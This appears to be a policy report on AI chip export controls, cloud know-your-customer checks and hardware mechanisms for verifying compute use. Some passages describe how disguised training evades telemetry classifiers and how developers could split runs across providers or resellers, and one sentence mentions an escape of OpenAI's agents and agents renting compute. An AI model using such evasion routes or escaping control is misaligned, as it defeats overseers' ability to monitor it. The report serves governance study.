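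Suppose a data centre in Japan owns 4,000 H100s. It rents 600 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company and 200 to a Japanese start-up that trains models for a Chinese retailer. The subsidiary's chips count towards the limit because of its parent. The start-up's chips count because, as Katten explains, the rule also covers customers who train models for a restricted company or provide models to it. WilmerHale reads the limit as covering all the access that such companies receive at a site. Neither customer reaches the limit alone, but their 800 chips add up to 12.7 million TPP, which is over it. Anyone who knows this needs a licence to send the data centre additional advanced chips, even if those chips are for its Japanese customers.

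The operator can't solve the problem by moving 100 of those chips to a second building. The rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, and an ordinary digital network is enough to link them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators and run a separate project at each. If it joined the chips for one large run, it would arguably create the link that the rule describes.

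The rule can also cover chips that a data centre installed years ago. If the Japanese operator was below the limit when it bought its hardware and later takes on more Chinese customers, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, and the operator itself must get a licence. This applies even to an owner that had no part in importing the chips. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign servers.

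The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. Section 744.24 would stop a Chinese company from renting 5,000 H100s in Tokyo but not in Virginia. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping Chinese developers from training advanced models, though US investigators can reach an American site more easily.

### What a supplier has to know

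Suppliers break the rule only if they have "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability of such use. A supplier with good reason to suspect it therefore can't avoid liability by not asking.

BIS also expects suppliers to collect records of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives NVIDIA and the server makers a reason to check data centres that BIS has no staff to visit, although these suppliers can examine only the customers that a data centre discloses.

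Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". For a foreign operator, losing access to the next generation of American chips may be a greater threat than a fine from a government it can ignore. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that it is unclear what happens to an operator whose application is still pending on the ninetieth day. BIS promises to decide applications case by case but has not named the factors it will weigh.

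The rule exempts recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a shopper or viewer. The data centre may provide computing power above the limit if the customer uses it only for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new text, images or software doesn't qualify. The exemption is uncertain, because BIS writes in its introduction to the rule that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

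BIS now also says that the October 2023 wording about exports "for" a Chinese company already covered data centres where such a company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power. The operator in the Japanese example is not affected, because the Chinese share is only a fifth, but an operator whose data centre was built mainly for one Chinese customer may have been breaking the law for three years. BIS wants companies in that position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable", and the companies have a good defence in the 2009 and 2014 advice.

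### The five added countries

The rule also requires a licence for sending advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips sent to these countries will end up with prohibited users. This brings the number of countries covered by the licence requirement to about 45, according to The Legal 500.

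Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. Microsoft can therefore expand in Malaysia without one, while a Malaysian cloud company buying the same servers has to wait for a licence. The report includes the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). The exclusion does not apply to section 744.24, so an American operator with too many Chinese customers abroad still needs a licence.

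### The bills in Congress

A later administration could withdraw all of this as easily as the present one withdrew the Diffusion Rule, but Congress is close to making part of the policy permanent. The AI Overwatch Act would limit which chips American companies may sell to China, and the MATCH Act would limit China's access to the machines for making its own.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April by six senators from both parties, would require BIS to refuse every licence to export a "restricted" chip to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to a company based in one of them. Restricted chips are those with at least 21,000 TPP. The H200 is below that threshold, AMD's MI325X is below it by less than half a per cent, and the B200, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, is well above it. For chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, the threshold falls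 to 4,800 TPP, or lower still for chips with high performance relative to their area. NVIDIA could therefore not design a new chip that only just complies with the rules, as it did with the H800.

Older and slower chips would need a licence, and BIS would have to send Congress each application at least 30 days before approving it. BIS would also have to certify that the buyer will not support China's military or intelligence services and that the sale will not reduce America's lead in installed computing power. Existing licences would end when the act became law. BIS would then refuse all new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Secretary delivered a national AI strategy to Congress.

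The somewhat different version now before Congress would block Blackwell-calibre chips for at least 18 months, according to Maggie Eastland in Bloomberg (4 December 2026), and it includes provisions against renting chips in overseas data centres. The White House supplied provisions of this kind, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November. If they become law, BIS will have a much stronger legal basis for rules like section 744.24.

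The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment, most of it from allied countries. US officials would first negotiate with those countries' governments, and the administration would then impose the controls on foreign companies directly. The main targets are ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing certain machines it had already sold to China. The current text would require ASML to get US permission instead. This is a real concession to the toolmakers, because the machines need regular servicing and a ban would gradually have shut some of them down.

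Both bills are part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy for the US military. So is the Chip Security Act, which would require a way of tracking exported chips. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. As of 4 December, the leaders had not published the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures have a much better chance than they would alone. Trump had not publicly endorsed them at the time of The Korea Times's report, but he has often said that China should not get Blackwell chips.

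### Effects so far

NVIDIA's legal sales to China have shrunk but not ended. According to Eastland, the company earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, a rate of nearly $10 billion a year. NVIDIA said it had stopped selling H200s under licence and told investors to expect no revenue from China. The January decision to open the Chinese market to the H200 has thus had no lasting effect on sales.

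Smuggling is much harder to measure, but one case gives an idea of its possible scale. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between NVIDIA and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nobody has established how many, if any. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. If 1% of them had gone to China, that would be 3,000 chips, four times the number of H100s that a data centre may now rent to Chinese customers without a licence.

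The rise in South-East Asian chip imports is weaker evidence of smuggling than it looks. Some of the chips may have gone on to China, but a Chinese company that could legally rent them in Malaysia had little reason to risk smuggling them. American cloud companies were also building data centres in the region. Trade figures show where the chips first landed, not who used them. They also show that demand moved when the rules changed, so a control only on sales to China could not have worked for long.

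DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known test of whether less compute means worse models. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a sixth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. DeepSeek claimed that it performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time, and critics of the controls took this as proof that clever engineering can make up for missing chips. But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which NVIDIA had designed to pass the faulty 2022 test, so the model is better evidence of the gap in the first rule than of how a working control would perform. The result is also two years old. If the compute in frontier runs has kept growing at 4.4 times a year, a leading run today is about 19 times larger than one at that time, and a developer with a few thousand chips has a much larger gap to make up.

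### Would China make its own chips anyway?

Critics warn that the controls will speed up Chinese chipmaking. A Chinese developer that can't buy from NVIDIA buys from Huawei, which spends the money on developing better chips. SMIC gets the manufacturing orders and gains practice. Critics expect that after some years China will no longer need American chips, and the United States will have lost both the market and its leverage. SMIC's 20 per cent growth in a single quarter of 2026 fits this account.

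Supporters reply that China was trying to become self-sufficient long before October 2022 and would keep trying if the controls were lifted. On this view, selling it American chips would give its developers more computing power now without reducing later competition from Chinese chipmakers. Both sides are guessing about what Beijing would do. The strategy required by the AI Overwatch Act would have to determine whether China would cut back its own chip production if its companies could buy American chips, but the sponsors want the ban in place before that is determined.

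Their stronger reply is to control the chipmaking machines as well. Huawei can't fill its chip orders unless a factory can print the circuits, and China still can't buy ASML's most advanced equipment. This is why the December 2024 rules and the MATCH Act matter so much to the policy. Controlling the machines also makes the policy depend on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies would lose the sales. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. If these allies refuse and Washington tries to compel them, toolmakers will have good reason to redesign their products without American parts.

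Much of the disagreement is about how soon AI will reach a decisive level. Someone who expects this within three or four years can accept that the controls will help Chinese chipmakers in the 2030s, because the lead will matter most before then. Someone who expects slow progress over decades will think it foolish to create a permanent competitor in exchange for a few years' delay.

### Lost sales

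NVIDIA has long argued against tighter controls, saying that American companies need to compete in China. Money from Chinese customers pays for research, and engineers who learn to write software for NVIDIA's chips tend to keep using them. The company has also lobbied hard against limits on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to The Korea Times.

NVIDIA's immediate loss is smaller than the size of the Chinese market suggests. TSMC can make only a limited number of advanced chips, and as long as other buyers are waiting, a chip that NVIDIA doesn't sell in China goes to one of them. In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, the lead sponsor of the AI Overwatch Act, tried to give American customers priority in buying scarce chips, and NVIDIA helped to defeat the proposal. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that the highest-end chips should go to American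 companies. If supply ever exceeds demand, NVIDIA will lose a sale each time a licence is refused.

The controls could also lose American chipmakers sales in third countries. A data centre operator in Thailand has reason to consider Huawei, even if Huawei's chips are slower, when buying American chips means getting a licence for each expansion, opening its customer records to its supplier and risking its supply if it takes on the wrong tenant. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association makes a related complaint that compulsory tracking could undermine trust in American chips around the world. Supporters can answer that most buyers will put up with a lot of paperwork for a much better product. That is true only while American chips are much better, which gives supporters another reason to want to hold back China's chipmakers.

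## Making cloud providers check their customers

Section 744.24 requires chip suppliers to ask data centres who their customers are. Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) rules would put that duty on the company that rents out the chips. Banks already have to identify a customer and its ultimate owners, monitor the account and report suspicious activity to the government. Supporters think a cloud provider should do the same for anyone who wants enough compute to train a frontier model.

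Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out how such checks could work in the United States. They argue that rented compute is easier to control than sold chips. Once a chip has gone abroad, the seller can't take it back or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider supplies computing time as the customer uses it, so it can reduce or cut off access. It also already knows how much each customer has used, because it charges by the hour.

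Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting compute to Chinese companies because they feared it would push Chinese developers towards their own chips or other suppliers. They wanted providers to refuse above-threshold compute only to companies on the Entity List, a US export blacklist, that had no licence. Providers would monitor large rentals by other Chinese customers but not block them.

Cutting off a customer works only before the training run finishes. A customer that has copied the finished weights to its own machines keeps the model, so the provider has to notice the problem during the weeks of training.

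### The threshold and the records

Egan and Heim would require checks once a customer's total compute reached the amount used to train a model such as GPT-4, and would have the government review that threshold regularly. Belfield puts the amount at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which a customer would reach by running about 6,500 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The provider's systems would raise a warning at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which this customer would reach on days 45 and 72. If the customer reached the full threshold without passing the check, the provider would end the customer's access.

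They don't expect this to happen often. Anyone who needs thousands of chips has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff beforehand, and most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

However, customers use compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. Egan and Heim note that these experiments can bring the total to between two and four times the compute of the run itself. This hardly matters for an identity check, since it only means that a few more companies fill in forms. But if a licence depended on the same total, a developer might need permission for a run that used half the legal limit.

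The provider would record the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and board members. It would also record the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25 per cent of it. It would check all this against official registers, ask what the compute is for and whether the customer will sublet it, and keep a record of which customers it accepted and refused. As a side effect, an AI agent could not openly rent compute for itself, because it isn't a legal entity. Egan and Heim put this point in a footnote in 2023, but it looks more important since the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

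Providers would report only customers who fit a high-risk profile set by the government. The suggested signs include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, unexplained funding, heavy data traffic with a country of concern, and a senior manager with a post at a research institution there. Some of these would flag many innocent people, since many AI researchers have ties to Chinese universities. Another sign, a request for far more compute than today's leading models need, would also flag any developer planning the next generation of models.

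### Four roles for a provider

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a wider system that includes the identity check, with the provider acting as securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider protects the developer's weights and data with guarded buildings, up-to-date firmware and network defences. Heim and colleagues think a careful provider and customer can together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not hackers backed by a state. As a record keeper, the provider stores data on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a harmful model back to its developer. It would usually keep these records itself and hand them over when the law requires. As a verifier, it compares what the customer has declared with what the chips are doing. As an enforcer, it withholds compute until the developer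 has the necessary approval, and slows or stops a job that breaks the rules.

Cloud providers already keep detailed records and can close an account whenever they like. Verifying what a customer is doing is harder, because providers promise not to look at customers' code or data.

### What a provider can tell without looking inside

A provider can estimate how much compute a customer used from its billing records, which show what chips the customer rented and for how long. By assuming a utilisation rate, the provider can calculate roughly the most compute that any single training run could have used. The actual figure may be lower, because the customer may have divided the time among several jobs. Data from on-chip counters, power consumption and network traffic allow a closer estimate. Customers can fake a name or an address, but Heim and colleagues consider billing data very difficult or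 impossible for them to alter.

How a customer uses the chips also gives clues to the type of work. A large training run keeps thousands of chips on a fast network almost constantly busy. The chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. A model serving the public, by contrast, constantly receives questions and sends back answers over the internet. Providers interviewed by Heim and colleagues said they often already collect data on this usage to improve their service. These data cannot show which texts a developer trained on or whether it carried out a safety test. The customer would need special functions in the chip to prove such things without exposing the code.

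Early classifiers recognised AI work with about 95 per cent accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warned that a 5 per cent error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a more accurate classifier. It used nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip. It separated training from all other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work as training.

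Each of those judgements used 30 seconds of readings, so a provider watching one chip all day would make 2,880 of them. At that error rate, it would get about 88 false alarms from a chip that never trained anything. The provider would therefore have to act only on patterns that persist, which suits frontier training because runs last for weeks. Waiting helps less if the errors come mostly from a few kinds of work that always resemble training.

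Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their classifier with 20 families of disguise. The classifier caught between 43 and 87 per cent of disguises it had not seen when the evader had studied how it worked. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips. That is encouraging for detecting frontier runs, which use many chips, although the largest machines in the test had eight.

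These results also depend on genuine readings. An ordinary cloud customer doesn't control the machine's underlying software, so the provider can trust what it reads. Customers who rent "bare metal", machines on which they run all the software themselves, could send back false readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signs of use that remain visible on these machines, such as changes in how long calculations take.

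Another solution is to measure a chip's electrical current from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200 chip. From five seconds of current, their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on AI models it had not been trained on. They also tested four ways of disguising a workload. After training on other disguises, the classifier detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, until they added a rule for that disguise, which raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. An unanticipated disguise might evade detection as often as the fourth did before they added the rule.

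Disguising training is expensive, though. The four methods slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent, so a 90-day run would take 125 to 293 days, and a customer who rents by the hour would pay for the extra days.

### One check from start to finish

Suppose the law requires an identity check at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a licence for any run above 10^26 FLOP. Northmere, an invented start-up, asks a cloud provider for 40,000 H100s for 90 days.

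The provider finds Northmere in the company register and checks its directors' documents. An investment fund owns 30 per cent of the shares, above the 25 per cent threshold, so the provider asks who controls the fund. A Canadian businesswoman does, and she is on no sanctions list. If Northmere had refused to answer, the provider would have turned down the order and reported it.

At 40 per cent utilisation the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a run that needs a licence. The provider checks the regulator's list and finds no licence for Northmere. Northmere explains that it will train two separate models, each using half the chips and about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider approves the order on that condition.

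For nine days, each half of the cluster exchanges data only within itself. On day 10, all 40,000 chips begin working as a single job, which would reach about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of the rental. Northmere has used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP so far. A provider that only counted operations would not notice a problem until day 73, when the total would pass 10^26 FLOP. Northmere's provider instead asks for an explanation, finds it unconvincing, reports the matter to the regulator and suspends the job. Northmere can go back to two separate runs or apply for a licence.

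At $2 per chip-hour, the provider risks losing $1.9 million in rent for each day of suspension, so it has an incentive to accept a weak explanation. US banks were in a similar position, and Egan and Heim recount that they largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Northmere's contract alone is worth $173 million, so a fine on a cloud provider would have to be much larger than $500,000 to have the same effect.

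### The American rule of January 2024

The US government proposed part of such a scheme on 29 January 2024. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, American companies renting out computing infrastructure would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers ran identification programmes too. Arnold & Porter's *Dept of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product* (2024) traces the identity checks to an executive order that Trump signed in January 2021. Biden's order of October 2023 extended the checks to resellers and added a duty to report large AI training runs.

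Providers would have had to report any dealing with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model that someone could use for malicious cyber activity. According to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), the duty depended on "knowledge", as in export law, and the authorities could infer knowledge from wilful blindness. In *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, Wilson Sonsini criticised the description of the models as too general and expected the broad definition of a provider to cover smaller companies.

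The proposal gave providers a weak role as enforcers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* describes "special measures" that would restrict malicious users' access. Heim and colleagues point out that these measures covered only foreign customers with a record of harmful cyber activity, so the government could not have stopped a foreign customer without such a record from training a model and misusing it later. The rule did not cover American customers.

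Public comments on the Commerce Department's proposed rule closed in April 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which contained the instruction behind the training reports, but left in place his own earlier instruction on identity checks.

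The January 2026 rule on exporting chips like the H200 to China includes a know-your-customer (KYC) duty. According to the Federal Register, the company receiving the chips must screen its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access. Chinese companies must therefore enforce American policy against their own customers. NVIDIA has since stopped selling the H200 in China under licence.

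### Ways around the check

Google trains its models on its own chips, so no outside provider can refuse it service. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, but they accept that a company checking itself has a strong incentive to hide violations. They suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for data centres. The regulator would then do most of the checking, and the KYC scheme would add little. Biden's order also required owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100s at peak speed, so a cluster of 32,500, which can complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, would have gone unreported.

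A cloud provider isn't always independent of the AI developer that rents from it. Microsoft has been a close partner of OpenAI, and Amazon of Anthropic, and both sides gain from fast progress. Heim and colleagues propose rules to keep the provider sufficiently independent of its customer, with the help of antitrust law if necessary.

A developer could also split its run among several providers and stay below the threshold at each, just as some bank customers break up cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold is just above current models, the developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips. This is a good argument about developers training a next-generation model, but a developer that wants to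 exceed the threshold by half needs only two providers. It could even use them one after the other, so providers would have to monitor how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total.

Splitting a training run has also become more practical. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet by computers that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which leaves providers little traffic to notice. The largest models trained this way had about 10 billion parameters, far below the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still warns that frontier runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if the method continues to scale.

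Providers could detect a training run split between them by sharing customer information, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim want the authorities to publish guidance on this, as they did for sharing information about cyber threats. They also suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. This would miss a developer that used a different shell company with each provider, unless the providers also compared beneficial owners.

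Resellers also make it hard for providers to see who is using their chips. If a reseller rents 10,000 chips and sublets them to 50 customers, the provider sees only one customer, whose documents are in order. The January 2024 proposal would have required providers to ensure that foreign resellers checked their own customers. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate subletting and that the government look for covert resale. Usage data would also help, because 50 small jobs look different from one large run.

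A developer refused by an American provider may go to one in another country. The American provider then loses the business, and the training run goes ahead. Egan and Heim propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them. Heim and colleagues consider making access to advanced chips conditional on adopting the scheme. They concede that this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips. The condition would have little force against a provider that uses Huawei's chips.

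### Privacy and cost

A spy or competitor who saw usage data would learn when a developer is starting its next model and how large it will be. Foreign customers have reason to worry about who might see this data. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and that the European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

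They suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and that reports on a customer from an allied country go to that country's government. They also point out that European privacy law protects individuals much more than companies. This makes it easier to collect records of a company's chip-hours, but a beneficial owner's home address and date of birth are still personal data.

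Banks' experience suggests that KYC can be very expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. They expect checks on compute customers to cost far less, because only a few providers and customers buy or sell such large quantities. Even a $1 million background investigation would add less than 1 per cent to Northmere's bill. The January 2024 proposal would have lost much of this advantage because it required identity checks on every foreign customer, however little compute they used.

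## Building the authorisation check into the chip

Identity checks and export licences depend on documents, which are little use once a dishonest buyer has the chips. In late 2025 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte shipped servers containing NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to a customer in Malaysia. A year later it said these were the servers reportedly found in Shanghai, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on compute governance, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually use a shell company, which imports the chips legally into a third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

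*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that chips themselves check whether their users are authorised. It argues that export controls must be very broad to work, and that broad controls hurt American firms, risk alienating allies and are hard to enforce. If chips ran only for authorised users, the government could let exporters sell to more countries, and it could change the rules through a software update. The check could also cover developers such as Google that no outside cloud provider can refuse because they own their chips.

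### Attestation

Attestation lets someone remotely confirm which chip they are dealing with and what software controls it. The manufacturer builds a secret number, the private key, into each chip and keeps a register of matching public keys. The chip can use its private key to digitally sign a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the private key.

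Suppose an official in Washington wants to check a chip in Kuala Lumpur:

1. The official's computer sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware.
3. It signs the fingerprint together with the random number and sends back the result.
4. The official's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's register, and the fingerprint against a list of approved firmware.

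The random number prevents the owner from recording one good answer and sending it again later.

Leading AI chips can already do much of what an authorisation check requires. CNAS notes that Google uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and Apple uses similar ones to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones. To produce a signed statement of how much work it has done, a chip would need additional firmware to count its operations. CNAS proposes running such checks in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip whose contents the owner can't secretly alter. A developer could then prove the size of a training run without revealing the code.

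But the signature identifies a chip, not the person using it. To connect the chip to a company, a regulator needs a register of chip owners, which CNAS also wants. If the owner is a cloud provider that rents the chip out, the regulator also needs the provider's customer records.

### Offline licensing

Many software companies sell programs that stop working unless the customer renews a licence key. Offline licensing applies the same idea to chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. The regulator, or a manufacturer acting for it, signs a message containing the chip's identity, a licence number and the permitted number of operations. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the owner has not used that licence before, and starts counting down the permitted operations.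 When none are left, it shuts down or slows until the owner supplies a new licence. The owner can carry the licence into the data centre on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

An H100 running at 40 per cent utilisation would use up a licence for 10^21 FLOP in about 29 days. If a thief stole the chip halfway through, it would work for another two weeks. If a developer started a 10^26 FLOP run on 32,500 H100s with one such licence each, the chips would stop at 3.25 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the way through. Smaller licences would further limit the damage from theft, but a fault at the licensing office would then shut down data centres sooner.

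*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding a minimal version of the authorisation check to existing chips through a firmware update, possibly within a year. The chips would need three fairly common security features. Firmware verification stops the owner from installing custom firmware that omits the check. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older official version that lacks it. Secure non-volatile memory keeps the list of used licences when the power goes off, so that nobody can use a licence twice.

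A determined owner might still defeat the firmware by physically attacking the few components it depends on. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Every block would separately check for a current authorisation, so an attacker would have no single point to disable. The design requires new chips and can't protect any already on the market.

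Offline licensing limits how much a chip can compute, but not what it computes. A licence issued for answering customers' questions would work just as well for training. This matters most for the largest companies. A 10^26 FLOP training run would occupy so little of OpenAI's capacity that the company could easily fit in an unapproved run under the licences for its everyday business. The regulator could shut down or severely limit the whole company, but it could not block one particular run with this mechanism alone. The method is much more precise against a smuggler who is entitled to no licences.

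### Limits on linking chips

Frontier training needs thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, so a government could let foreign customers buy chips that work well only in small groups. Each chip would hold a list of the chips it may work with. Before opening a fast connection, two chips would verify each other's identities, and a chip not on the list would get a slow connection or none. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this kind of arrangement a "fixed set" and treats both it and offline licensing as worth developing now.

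A customer limited to 256 H100s could run a finished model for the public or train a small one, but a 10^26 FLOP training run would take about 31 years.

NVIDIA has already sold chips with slower connections, the A800 and H800, but these slowed traffic to all other chips equally. Limiting which chips a chip can communicate with requires at least new firmware, and probably new hardware if the limit is to withstand an owner who controls the network equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that the same functions could improve the security of models during training, which might give developers a reason to want them.

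Developers could also get round the limit by training over the internet, as was done for INTELLECT-1. Preventing this would require slowing a group's ordinary internet connection, which customers need for loading data and serving users. The method has produced only fairly small models so far, but it may improve while chips sold today are still in use. A cluster limit also provides no evidence about who is training, since it only restricts the size of the job that any one group of chips can do.

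### Location from the speed of light

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. If the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server.

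The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables follow indirect routes, network equipment delays traffic and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the calculated radius. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer while the private key stays inside the chip. Radio and laser links through air or space are faster than fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious official would use a radius of 1,500 km.

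Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur and the landmark server is in Singapore, about 300 km away. A reply within 10 milliseconds is realistic over that distance. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or 17 by the fastest possible route, and the test can tell the two cities apart. The same 10-millisecond limit would not work for a chip that should be in Seoul, because Beijing and Shanghai are both less than 1,000 km away. The server would have to be in or near Seoul, and the limit only a millisecond or two. Officials can also use several servers. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

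Transformer reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Alphabet already does something similar to protect its chips from theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The method needs software or firmware and a network of landmark servers, but no new chip hardware.

Location verification is the closest of the four mechanisms to widespread use, but it reveals the least about training. H100s that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia would pass the check because they are where they should be. A chip that doesn't reply to the check may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or behind a firewall.

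### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, FlexHEG, combines these functions in one device and lets regulators change the rules later. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a three-part study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA.

Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, much smaller computer, the guarantee processor. This processor would monitor the instructions and data going through the AI chip, count the chip's operations and apply the rules it was given. It could sign a statement that the chip's use had complied with the rules, without disclosing the developer's data or code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building this hardware into new chips and adding it to existing ones. One option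 is to repurpose the network interface controller, which connects a chip to the rest of the cluster. If the controller stops passing data to the other chips, a large training run can't continue.

Larkfield, the invented company, must pause its training run twice for testing under its licence. If the licence is an ordinary one, the regulator relies on Larkfield to stop, and Larkfield could carry on and pay a fine instead. With FlexHEG, the guarantee processors in all 97,500 chips would add up the run's operations and stop it at each of these points until they received the regulator's signature.

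This would come much closer than offline licensing to enforcing permission for a particular run. It would also be much harder than counting, because the guarantee processors would have to recognise that thousands of separate calculations belong to the same model, even if the developer tried to disguise them as several smaller jobs. The system would still prove only that someone with a valid authorisation was using the chips, so a regulator would need other evidence of who that was.

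Nobody is selling such a device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls FlexHEGs "conceptual" modules. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security for its simpler proposal in 18 months to four years. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think FlexHEGs would offer the greatest advantage in agreements between countries, where each side would want proof that didn't depend on trusting the other.

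### The Chip Security Act

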